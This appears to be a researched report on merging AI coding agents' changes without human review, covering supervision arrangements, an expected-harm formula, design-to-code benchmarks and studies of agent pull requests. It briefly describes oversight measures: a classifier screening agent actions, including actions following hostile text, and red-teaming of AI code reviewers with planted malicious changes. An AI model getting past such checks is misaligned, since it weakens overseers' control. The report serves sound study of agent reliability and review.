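# Letting AI agents implement designs and merge code without human review: error rates and review practices

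## What the agent does and what "unsupervised" means

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands, repeating these steps until it marks the task as done. It consists of a language model, which produces text and code in response to text or images, and software that opens files, starts programs and passes the results back to the model. Earlier coding assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. An agent takes an instruction, often with a picture or document attached, and returns a finished set of changes to a working program. Many software companies have a second programmer read such changes before they take effect, a practice called code review. Some now let certain changes take effect without review.

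### The life of a change

Suppose a designer at an online shop gives an agent a screenshot of a new delivery-address form and asks it to add the form to the checkout page. Programmers call this design-to-code, which means producing a working interface from a screenshot, mock-up or design file. The screenshot shows where the fields and the button go, but not what should happen when a customer leaves out the postcode, presses the button twice or lives abroad. Those cases belong in a specification, a written statement of what the software must do. Each condition in it that someone can check as met or not met, such as "an order without a postcode does not go through", is an acceptance criterion. If the designer supplies only the screenshot, the agent has to guess whether and how to handle the cases it doesn't show.

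The agent first searches the shop's code repository, a shared store of files with a record of past changes, for the checkout page, similar forms and the code that saves addresses. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual page for that company's coding agent, describes three phases that blend together and repeat: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Claude Code can read across the whole project and run any command the programmer could run from the same terminal. It uses the result of each action to help choose the next. If told to fix failing tests, for instance, it might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again.

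Then the agent edits the files. Claude Code saves the old contents of each file first, so the programmer can go back, and so far the new form exists only in the agent's working copy. But an agent with a terminal can also send commands to databases and other remote systems, and the saved copies can't undo those.

Next the agent runs the program. For a change to an interface, it can start the site on a test server, open the page in a browser and use it. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to setting up such repeating work, includes a sample instruction file with these steps: click the new control, confirm the expected result, take screenshots before and after, look for new errors in the browser's log, measure the page's speed, and start again from the top if any step fails. This is a useful check, but the agent is testing its work against its own reading of the picture. If it took the postcode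 to be optional, it will test for an optional postcode, and the test will pass. In the simplest set-up the agent also decides when to stop. A programmer can instead set a goal and a maximum number of tries, and a second model then checks whether the goal has been met each time the agent is about to finish.

The finished work goes to the shop's code-hosting platform as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes awaiting a decision (Meta calls it a diff). This triggers the automated checks, meaning any test, scan or comparison that runs on every pull request without a person. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) mentions automated tests, scans for security holes, and checks that the new code doesn't damage existing features and fits with the rest of the project. An AI reviewer, a language model that examines a pull request and comments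 on, approves or rejects it, may also review the work. The platform enforces a merge gate, the conditions that a pull request must meet before it can merge. These conditions may or may not include a person's approval.

Merging a pull request, which Meta calls landing, adds its changes to the shared code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) sorts agents' pull requests into merged, closed without merging, and still open. Customers get the new form only at release, when the company installs the new version on the systems they use. Some companies try the new version on a private copy of the system first, and others release automatically after every merge. If the form then starts losing orders, the fault is an escaped defect, meaning one that passed every check and reached users. The shop's quickest remedy is usually a rollback, which returns the running system to its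 earlier version.

### Four arrangements of supervision

A person can come into this sequence early, late or not at all.

| Arrangement | When a person reads the code | How far an error may have got by then |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each edit | While the agent works | No further than the proposed edit |
| A person reads the finished pull request | Before the merge | The pull request |
| A person reads it after the merge | After the merge, sometimes after release | The shared code, possibly the running product |
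| Nobody reads it | Never | The running product, until a user or an alarm reveals it |

In this report, a change is unsupervised if it is merged before any person has read it, whether or not someone reads it later. The cutoff is the merge, even when the release comes later, because other programmers and agents start building on the shared code as soon as it includes the change.

Approving each edit is the closest supervision of the four, but it is no longer the default in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Recent versions instead start interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor in auto mode, where a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions in place of the person. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar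 systems or appear to follow hostile text the agent has read. It does not test whether a feature such as an address form works, so an edit can pass the classifier and still be wrong. Anthropic warns against using auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

A change is supervised if a person reads the code before it is merged, however freely the agent worked. Anthropic's guide to loops describes a routine that checks a chat channel every hour for bug reports and has agents write and compare fixes, with nobody present. If a programmer reads the resulting pull request the next morning before merging it, the change is supervised. A change is unsupervised if a programmer watches the agent all afternoon but merges the result without reading it. It is also unsupervised if a reviewer approves it without reading it, even though the platform records an approval.

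Public statements rarely make clear which arrangement a company uses. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described about 75% of the company's new code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", according to Hindustan Times' *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* (2026). That seems to mean that a person approves the code before it is merged, but it is unclear how closely anyone reads it.

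People may read only some of the changes after they are merged. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes that the company logs every automated approval with the reasoning behind it, and that people then review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A change outside the sample may never have a human reader. At the merge, changes that people will read later look the same as changes that no one will read, which is one reason to use a single term for both. Clinton also reports that the software company Intercom approves 19% of its pull requests automatically.

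### Trust as four measurable quantities

An organisation can at least estimate how often the agent is wrong, how often the checks miss the error, how much harm a missed error does, and whether the organisation can undo it. These questions are narrower than "Can the agent be trusted?", which is hard to answer because a reply would have to cover every task anyone might give the agent.

The four fit together in a rough formula for the harm to expect from one change:

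expected harm = *p* × *m* × [*u* × *S* + (1 − *u*) × *L*]

Here *p* is the chance that the change contains an error, and *m* is the chance that, if it does, the error gets past every check. *u* is the chance that the organisation can undo the error's effects. The error costs *S* if the organisation can undo them and *L* if it can't.

Suppose the shop's agent writes two changes. One moves a button on the address form. The other is a script that finds customers with duplicate addresses in the database and deletes the spare ones. The numbers that follow are invented. If each change has a 10% chance of being wrong and the checks miss 20% of errors, 2% of changes of either kind get past the checks with an error. A misplaced button costs perhaps $50 in lost orders before the shop puts it back, which always works, so the expected harm is 0.02 × $50, or $1. A faulty deletion script might cost $2,000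 if a backup restores the addresses and $100,000 if it doesn't. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the expected harm is 0.02 × (0.5 × $2,000 + 0.5 × $100,000), or $1,020.

So with the same agent, error rate and checks, one change has a thousand times the expected harm of the other. If half an hour of a programmer's reading costs $60, reading the button change costs more than the expected harm it could prevent. Reading the script is worthwhile even if the reader catches only one error in ten. In practice, *p* and *m* would also differ between the two changes. A comparison of screenshots may well reveal a misplaced button, whereas tests can miss a wrongly deleted address if none of them checks for it.

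Organisations that act on such differences sort changes into risk tiers, where all changes in a tier have the same review requirement. Clinton says Anthropic does this, with strict human approval for some entire codebases and automated approval elsewhere.

These quantities are hard to estimate. To find *p*, someone has to compare a sample of the agent's changes with their acceptance criteria, and where there are none, people may not agree on what counts as an error. The share of pull requests that fail to merge is a poor substitute. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 agent pull requests, half of them unmerged, and attributed 10 of the 30 failures mainly to disagreement over design and only 2 to incorrect code or failing checks. The revert rate, the share of merged changes later undone, misses faults that nobody has noticed and includes changes undone during redesign or tidying up. Because of those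 other reasons for undoing changes, the two researchers chose not to make reverts a main outcome.

Estimating *m* requires a set of known faults. One method is to run current checks on past bugs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Those bugs had already passed whatever checks existed when they merged, so a third is not a catch rate for errors in general. Another method is to plant faults deliberately, as Clinton's team does when it tries to get malicious changes past new AI reviewers. Under either method, an agent that misreads a specification may still write both the code and the tests from the same misreading, in which case the checks are weakest where the agent is wrong.

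How much harm a change does and how easily it can be undone depend less on the agent than on what the code can reach. A rollback brings back the old software, but it doesn't recall sent e-mails, refund card charges or restore deleted records. A company that has never rehearsed a rollback can only guess at *u*.

### Why the question has become pressing

Agents now produce a large part of the code at some companies, according to those companies. GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, reports that more than 40% of its pull requests in September 2026 started from an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, cites GitHub's explanation that the figure counts pull requests, not lines of code, and includes only agents it could detect, so the true share may be higher. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote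 more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026. Both companies sell coding agents, and their figures measure different things. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, points out that this is a general problem with such company figures, since some refer to new code and others to shipped code or to work that AI only assisted.

Neither figure counts unsupervised changes, but both show how much code there is to review. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but if reviewers had the same hours, each line would still get an eighth of the time. On GitHub, about 87% of agents' pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent. Anthropic says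 that human review has become a bottleneck, and Clinton recalls that once most developers ran several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review code. An organisation with this problem can add reviewers, limit the agents' output, let reviewers skim, or select some changes to merge before anyone has read them.

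## How accurately agents turn screenshots and design files into code

An organisation that wants to merge some interface changes without human review needs to estimate *p*, the chance that such a change contains an error. Most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In the design-to-code benchmarks of 2026, even the best agents make many errors, and a page that closely resembles the design may still work badly. But these benchmarks don't measure *p*, because most have the agent build a whole page or site from scratch. The shop's agent adds one form to a working checkout page, which is presumably easier.

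### What the agent receives

A screenshot is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels. The agent can read its text, guess that a rectangle with a word in it is a button, and estimate colours and distances. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* that a screenshot hides the containers that group a page's elements. In the address form, the postcode and town fields might share a container that stacks them when the window narrows, or they might be two separate boxes side by side. Both versions look the same in the screenshot, but the separate boxes may run off the screen on a phone. The agent also has to guess whether the shop already has a standard button to reuse.

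A design file, made in a drawing program, most often Figma, lists the elements of a page as a tree of layers. It gives each layer's position, size, font, text and exact colour, and often a component name. Icons and photographs often come as separate files. An agent with the design file can copy a colour's six-character web code, such as #0F1A20 for a near-black, while an agent with only a screenshot has to estimate it.

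But the file still describes a drawing, usually at one screen size, and its labels may be poor. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that component names were often informal, inconsistent or missing in the Figma designs for *VISTA*, their benchmark of web applications. They first tried having agents mark the elements that a user could click or type in. The agents often disagreed with people, especially about small controls and text links, so the team marked all 3,253 elements by hand. An agent that builds from the same file faces the same problem, because it has to decide which parts of the drawing should respond to the user.

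Exporting a design as data can add errors. *1D-Bench* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 204 page designs from e-commerce work at Alibaba, where the exported data may contain mistakes. Each model received the data and a picture of the correct page, and its result was scored against the picture. With one attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote code that would build and display in 63.6% of cases. This rose to 93.2% with up to three rounds, in which the model received the error messages after a failure or a comparison of its page with the correct one after a success. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 100% to 97.7%, so extra rounds can also break a page that worked.

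Even a perfect design file usually leaves out the same cases as a screenshot, such as what happens when a postcode is missing, so the agent still needs a specification.

### Three kinds of error, and what a similarity score detects

An agent's version of a design can look wrong, with a grey button where the design has a green one, or behave wrongly, with a button that displays "Saved" but saves nothing. Even when it looks and behaves as it should, the code can be hard to maintain. For example, if the agent has pinned every field in a form to coordinates that suit one phone, the form may work perfectly, but a programmer who adds a field will have to move all the others by hand.

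Appearance is the easiest of these to measure automatically. A program opens the finished page, takes a screenshot and compares it with the design. One method averages the colour difference at each pixel over the page. Another uses an image model such as CLIP to convert each picture into a long list of numbers representing its general content, then measures how close the two lists are. Both methods detect a missing photograph or a collapsed column, but they are much weaker on small errors, which may matter just as much to a customer.

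In 17 pull requests written with Claude Code, a programmer writing on techtrenches.dev counted 32 corrections after the agent had finished, or about two per pull request. These numbers are anecdotal because they come from one person's account of their own work. The corrections included failed builds and procedural mistakes as well as visual faults, and the programmer says none became a bug in the running product. The first time the agent built interface parts without opening the design file, it set button text to #FFFFFF instead of #0F1A20, used a stock icon instead of a custom one, chose the wrong border colour, drew a line 1 pixel thick instead of half a pixel, and rounded corners by 24 pixels instead of 8.

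If the designer chose near-black lettering, the button is probably light, and white lettering on it may be unreadable. But a pixel comparison would barely register the error. White and #0F1A20 differ by about 90% of the possible range. If the letters cover 600 of the 1,296,000 pixels in a 1,440 × 900 screenshot, the wrong colour raises the page's average error by 0.9 × 600 ÷ 1,296,000, or about 0.0004. That is tiny compared with the average error of 0.19 that Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured in *FIGMA2CODE* for pages by GPT-5, the model whose pages most resembled the designs by their main measure.

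Image models don't solve this. Guo and colleagues, who use CLIP in VISTA, caution that it doesn't verify exact spacing, lettering or colours. *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of successive versions of a page, each with a clear visual change. In 17 of the pairs, the similarity score hardly moved or moved the wrong way, for example rising when the page had got worse. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the details are right, although a very low one probably means that something large is wrong.

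These scores cannot detect most errors of behaviour and maintainability. An agent could place the whole design on the page as a single image and get a perfect similarity score, even though no button worked. The programmer's log also includes a security fault that no picture could reveal, which let any user write into someone else's chat by changing an identifier in a request.

### Whether the page works

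Guo and colleagues measured behaviour by operating the controls of ten applications, including a job board, an online shop and a chat service, with 128 pages in total. They tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus in Claude Code. The agents worked under five conditions. In one, they had only a written description and chose their own programming tools. In the other four, they also had screenshots, with or without a trimmed copy of the Figma file, and either chose their own tools or used ones the researchers prescribed.

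For every control in the design, VISTA's scoring program searches the finished page for a matching element and gives its position a score *L* between 0 and 1. It then tries the element out. A link should lead to another page, for instance, and a text box should accept text. The result is a behaviour score *B*, also between 0 and 1. The control's combined score is *L* × *B*, and the application's score is the average over all its controls. The three conditions with a free choice of tools give the cleanest comparison between inputs, because only the input changes:

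| The agent receives | Position | Behaviour | Combined | Similarity (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.489 | 0.315 | 0.242 | not reported |
| Description and screenshots | 0.507 | 0.322 | 0.264 | 0.728 |
| Description, screenshots and Figma data | 0.600 | 0.329 | 0.261 | 0.827 |

Adding the design file improved positions and general resemblance considerably but barely improved behaviour, which makes sense because a Figma drawing of a button mostly shows how it looks. Combined scores were lower with prescribed tools, at 0.229 with screenshots alone and 0.236 with screenshots and the design file.

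Guo and colleagues use the combined score to rank agents and say that it isn't an absolute measure of correctness. A score of 0.26 doesn't mean that 26% of the controls work, because a button that works perfectly gets only 0.3 if it scarcely overlaps the expected spot and its centre is 100 pixels away. The position scoring is lenient in other cases. Agents that had seen no picture still got a position score of 0.489, partly because a control up to 600 pixels off gets some credit, and probably also because most shops and job boards have similar layouts.

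The behaviour score and the similarity score rank the agents differently. GPT-5.5's pages resembled the designs most closely, with a CLIP score of 0.853, but had the lowest behaviour score, 0.283. Claude Opus had the highest behaviour score, 0.336, with a CLIP score of 0.764. A company that chose its agent by comparing screenshots would have picked the one whose controls worked least well. The test covered only ten applications, however, so some of the gap in behaviour scores may be due to chance.

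VISTA's online results, *Benchmark · Leaderboard*, include later models. When agents have the design file and can choose their tools freely, Anthropic's Fable 5 ranks first among the models run in Claude Code, on a chart whose scale ends at 0.30. All three OpenAI models on the chart did worse with the 26 May release of Codex than with the 30 April release. If that isn't due to chance either, updating the software around a model can raise the error rate even when the model stays the same, and an organisation would have to measure *p* again after each update.

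*Vision2Web* (He, Hong et al., 2026) used a larger sample and older models. Its 193 tasks came from real websites: 100 single pages without interaction, 66 sites of several linked pages, and 27 complete sites with working features such as accounts and records. Eight models available in January 2026 attempted the tasks in both Claude Code and OpenHands, an open-source agent program. For the interactive sites, another agent followed fixed test scripts, and the functional score is the percentage of tests passed. A separate model compared each page with its design, part by part, and gave a visual score from 0 to 100.

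Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands was the strongest agent overall. Its visual score on single pages was 58.9 at desktop size, 53.7 on a tablet and 47.7 on a phone, even though it had received a picture of the page at each size. On the linked sites, its visual score was 46.5 and it passed 66.7% of the tests. On complete sites, its visual score was 38.4 and it passed 57.6%. GPT-5 passed 49.7% of the tests on complete sites, but its visual score was only 18.3. GPT-5.5 did the reverse in VISTA, reproducing appearance better than behaviour, so neither score can replace the other.

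He and colleagues also found that homepages usually came out reasonably well, but later pages had missing parts and broken links. Agents tended to choose images by file name, and used the wrong ones when the names were unhelpful. On complete sites, Opus 4.5 passed 66.3% of tests of navigation and 49.2% of tests of forms, the category that would include the shop's address form. It passed 43.6% of tests that create, read, change or delete records, and 33.3% of those that involve files and media. In general, the agents were weaker where the site had to store and update information correctly, and a picture gives little help with that.

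These figures also contain some error. People who checked 250 of the test results agreed with the testing agent on 218 (87.2%). The visual judge's rankings correlated at 0.66 with people's rankings, while different people's rankings correlated at 0.78 with each other. Gaps of a few points between agents therefore mean little, but the drop from single pages to complete sites is much larger.

### Code that is hard to maintain

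The FIGMA2CODE benchmark examines the code itself most closely. Gui and colleagues selected 213 pages from about 30,000 that designers had published on Figma's community site. They gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 a picture of each page and its design data, and told them to write code that adapts to different screens and is easy to maintain. They prompted the models directly rather than running them as agents that could open the resulting page and correct it.

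To judge the code, Gui and colleagues measured the share of elements at fixed positions, which don't move when the screen changes size. They also measured the share of style settings with one-off values, such as a width of exactly 123 pixels, instead of a team's standard sizes and colours. Finally, they counted the page elements with meaningful labels such as "header" or "article", which help programmers navigate the code and help blind users' screen-reading software. The similarity figures below come from an image model that works much like CLIP.

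| Model | Similarity to the design | Fixed positions | One-off style values | Meaningful labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 14% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 11% | 25% | 29% |
| Grok 4 | 0.80 | 31% | 50% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.78 | 10% | 23% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 3% | 2% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 | 1% | 1% | 36% |

The models whose pages looked most like the designs generally wrote more rigid code. In a sample of Grok 4's output, a box 335 pixels wide starts 20 pixels from the left edge, so its last 35 pixels are cut off on a phone screen 320 pixels wide. This problem would not appear in a screenshot at the designer's screen size.

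Much of the rigidity seems to come from the model copying coordinates from the design file into the code. Gui and colleagues tested this by giving one model, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the picture, the design data, or both. With the picture alone, its similarity score was 0.57, and the code had practically no fixed positions or one-off values. With the design data alone, similarity rose to 0.68, but 5% of the elements had fixed positions and 6% of the style settings had one-off values. With both, similarity was 0.69 and those shares fell to 3% and 2%. Supplying both therefore seems best, though someone still has to check the result at other screen sizes.

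The same comparison included a plug-in that translates design files into code using fixed rules instead of a language model. It had the lowest pixel error of any method, 0.12, but 58% of its elements were at fixed positions and its code had almost no meaningful labels. An organisation that accepted pages on pixel error alone would have preferred the plug-in's code, even though it is probably the hardest to maintain.

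The counts are indirect evidence, because Gui and colleagues did not have programmers try to extend the pages. Llama 4 Scout's code was tidy, but its pages had the second-lowest similarity of the ten models, and a simplified page is easier to keep tidy. The models also had no standard buttons and colours to reuse, as an agent in an established project could. But Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 150 systems, also conclude that code can reproduce a design's appearance without being easy to maintain or behaving correctly, so the pattern isn't limited to this benchmark.

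### Changing an interface that already exists

The shop's agent will more often change a page than create one, and for changes the existing code matters more than a picture. *DesignBench* (Xiao, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 900 web pages, including 359 requests for a change and 111 repairs of visible faults such as overlapping text. The models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. For both changes and repairs, models that received only the code did better than models that received only a picture of the page, and supplying both added little. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because code carries more precise information. The finding is mainly of historical interest, since present-day agents routinely read the project's code. Still, a better screenshot probably won't help much when the request is to alter a button.

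The models' main difficulty was finding the right lines to change. Xiao and colleagues compared the places each model changed with those changed in a reference solution, dividing the number changed in both by the number changed in either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 0.56 and 0.77 on requested changes, depending on the programming framework. GPT-4o graded the same work on how well it met the request, and its average scores were higher, between 8.0 and 9.2 out of 10. Part of the mismatch with the reference solution is harmless, because there is often more than one good way to make a change. Some of it may come from edits that nobody requested, which a comparison of the finished screen wouldn't necessarily reveal.

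### From single properties to whole screens

Average scores can make an agent look more reliable than it is, because a screen with one bad error is still a faulty screen. Suppose a screen has 20 visible properties, such as colours, font sizes and gaps, and the agent gets each of them right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 20 are right is

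0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A third of the screens would have at least one error. To get 95% of screens entirely right, the agent would need about 99.7% accuracy on each property.

Real errors often share a cause, so they aren't independent. In the programmer's log, the text colour, icon, border, line and corners were all wrong because the agent hadn't opened the design. The programmer then added a standing instruction to fetch the exact values and a screenshot before writing any component, and reports that this removed about 80% of the rounds of interface fixes. Similarly, one wrong value in a shared colour setting alters every button that uses it, and a field that is too wide pushes its neighbours out of place.

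Clustered errors can greatly change the share of faulty screens. Suppose the agent reads the design file for 95% of screens and gets all 20 properties right, but works from memory for the other 5% and gets each property right only 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 98%, but about 95% of the screens have no errors and the rest have eight each on average. If the errors were independent, a faulty screen would usually have just one or two. Someone glancing at the page would probably notice eight errors but could easily miss a single wrong shade. An organisation therefore has to count the faulty screens directly, because it can't work out their share from the average accuracy per property.

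*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this kind of counting for whole applications, with newer models that include GPT-5.6 Sol and an August 2026 version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. The agents worked from written requirements with no design to match, so the results don't measure how accurately agents copy one. For each application, the researchers decided beforehand which tasks were essential and which conditions each task had to meet. For example, saved changes might have to still be there after the user reloads the page. An application succeeded only if every essential task met all of its conditions and at least 80% of its criteria overall.

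Across five models in OpenHands and 70 applications, the average task score was 87.7%, but only 51.5% of attempts produced an application that succeeded. On a separate set of 30 problems, nearly a third of the failed attempts had a task score of at least 90%. More than half of the failures on that set came solely from missing an essential condition, such as rejecting invalid input. The agents scored highest on responding to clicks and other actions (95.3% on average) and lowest on visual quality (70.5%). The visual score partly reflects taste, since some tasks are scored by comparing the application's presentation with a reference application's, with half credit for being equally good.

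Each model attempted every application three times. On average, a model had both successes and failures on 48.6% of the applications. An AI judge graded the attempts, so inconsistent grading may account for some of the variation. Even so, an organisation that tries an agent once on a few sample screens could easily overestimate or underestimate its accuracy.

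## What happens to agents' changes in real projects

GitHub keeps a record of each pull request in a public repository, showing who opened it, who commented, whether it merged, and what later happened to the same files. Researchers have used these records to compare agents with people. By most of their measures, agents' merged changes cause about as many later problems as people's, although results differ widely between agents. These measures are crude, and the data come from open-source projects, mostly from 2025.

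Four of the studies below also draw on the same collection, AIDev, which covers pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Cognition's Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, among others. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than if each had used a separate collection.

### What the record can and cannot show

Suppose the shop's agent opens its pull request for the address form. The record might later include any of the events below, but each can happen to a correct change, and a faulty change may have none of them.

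| Event | It can happen to a correct change if | A faulty change can avoid it if |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without merging | Someone else has already built the form | Nobody notices the fault |
| Edited before the merge | The reviewer prefers different names in the code | The reviewer overlooks the fault |
| Reverted | The shop decides to drop the form | A programmer repairs the fault instead of undoing the change |
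| Followed by more edits | The form gains new fields | No customer reports the fault |
| Linked to an incident | A different change set off the failure | The fault loses a few orders a week, too few to raise an alarm |

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases where a change's outcome is a misleading guide to its quality. In one, from the crewAI project, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, put the same results into a model's instructions twice. Nobody approved the change, and after eight days Devin closed it for inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

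In the other case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio project, opened a Codex fix and merged it four minutes later, with no comments. The fix was meant to store a sound's frequency data so that the program wouldn't recompute it when a user zoomed in. But the new code never fills the field it checks, so the program still recomputes the data every time for decoded audio.

### Why projects merge or reject agents' changes

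Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 agent pull requests from popular projects. Of the 353 rejected ones, 126 (35.7%) had clearly failed, for example because tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or a long silence. The other 117 (33.1%) contained no usable evidence of why they were rejected. The share of rejections that reflect an agent's error could therefore be from about 36% to 69%, depending on how many of the unexplained ones do.

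These shares allow a rough lower estimate of *p*, the agents' error rate. The sample came from 9,799 pull requests with human comments, and projects rejected 37% of those. If the sample is representative, projects rejected at least 13% of the 9,799 because the agent's work was faulty. Counting every unexplained rejection as the agent's fault raises that to 25%. Some merged changes were presumably wrong too, which would make *p* higher. Nachuma and Zibran blamed faulty code for a far smaller share of failures in their sample, which suggests these estimates depend heavily on the sample and on how the readers classify each case.

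Most of the 364 merged pull requests (79.1%) show no request for a revision and no edit by a reviewer. In 15.4%, a reviewer either asked the agent for changes or edited the code directly, commonly to add tests or follow the project's conventions. This happened in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but in only 1 of Codex's 167. The record doesn't show whether Codex's changes needed no correction or people looked at them less closely.

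Merge rates also depend on who is allowed to merge. Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all from Devin, with 953 human ones opened in the same five projects in the first half of 2025. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's. Part of this gap comes from reviewers, since a second person approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Of those approved, 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's were merged. Without such approval, 12% of the agents' were merged and 61% of the people's, mostly because the author merged them. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rate is 39% for agents and 35% for people.

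Merge rates also vary with a project's history of accepting agents' work. Qi and colleagues examined 1,105 performance fixes, which are changes meant to make a program faster or use fewer resources, that had been either accepted or rejected. Projects that had merged the smallest share of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged the largest share accepted 84%. Whether a fix came with tests made no detectable difference. Projects merged 55% of the fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that didn't. An organisation that judges its agent by merge rate is therefore partly measuring how readily it accepts agents' changes.

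### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainer

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an experiment that avoids some of these problems, because the reviewers weren't told whether a person or an agent had written each change. The result is dated, though, because the agents used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and even the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is several generations old.

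METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent tries to fix each problem, and a set of tests checks whether it has succeeded. Four maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide which changes to merge, reviewed 296 agent changes to three projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

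Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent changes that passed the tests. On average, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because the code had bugs, didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Only the second group counts towards *m*, the chance that an error gets past the checks, so we can't conclude that the tests missed errors in half of the changes. The agents also had just one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would usually get, and METR thinks that better instructions could probably resolve many of the objections. On the other hand, the maintainers had agreed to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The tasks were also small, as the original human fixes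 changed about 17 lines on average.

The study's result for human changes may stay useful longer than its other results. These maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted, although they had to work without the usual automated checks. One reviewer's decision is therefore a noisy measure of whether a change is good. An organisation that estimates *p* from such decisions should also have reviewers judge some human changes, without telling them which changes are human.

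### New features, interfaces and other kinds of task

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) has the most detailed results by task. The researchers collected 9,428 agent pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, up to 20 November 2025. A language model summarised each pull request, and a program grouped the summaries by topic. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and found that 87 were in a suitable group. They then divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts to see whether merge rates changed over time.

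| Kind of task | Approximate share merged |
|---|---|
| Build and test automation, updates to outside software packages, documentation, typing errors | 80% or more for most of the period |
| User interfaces, new functions, logging, cloud services | 60–80% |
| Features that use language models, model evaluation, JSON templates (structured data files) | Below 60% in at least one part of the period |

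Projects merged about 85% of people's pull requests across all kinds of task. They merged agents' interface work and new functions, the two kinds closest to the shop's address form, less often than that. The merge rates for both kinds rose over the period, perhaps because the agents improved, or because people learned to write better instructions and keep the harder tasks for themselves.

One project in the study, Kiln, shows how task scope can matter. Codex made a narrow change to the project's test configuration, which passed all 14 automated checks and merged within about a day. A later and broader Codex change stayed open for about five weeks. The developer wrote of having "to fix a lot, especially on UI side", and closed the change because it still lacked a way to renew users' login tokens.

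These merge rates don't show how often agents' interface code is wrong, since Mazloomzadeh and colleagues don't break down later faults by task. They also studied only Python projects, whereas most browser interface code is in JavaScript or TypeScript. A high merge rate also doesn't prove that a kind of task is safe to delegate. Changes to software licences and access tokens had some of the highest merge rates, but they were also the rarest, and people may have given agents only the simplest of them.

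### Reverts, repairs and security faults

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed changes after they were merged. The study covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 4,027 by people, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most, retrieved the edits made to that file over the next 90 days, and looked for commit messages that described a revert.

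| Author | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 52 |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance could easily explain, and even those differences may not come from the quality of the code. The human changes came from 810 projects that agents had also worked on, but the agents' changes came from all 2,807 projects in the study, so Codex may have worked on projects that revert changes less often. In the performance study, the person running Codex merged 81% of its merged changes, and such merges usually took minutes and had no recorded review. A project run like that may also have fewer people to notice a fault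 and undo it.

The percentages are uncertain. As Kraishan describes it, the method seems able to count a revert of someone else's change to the same file. It also misses faults that a programmer fixes without calling the edit a revert.

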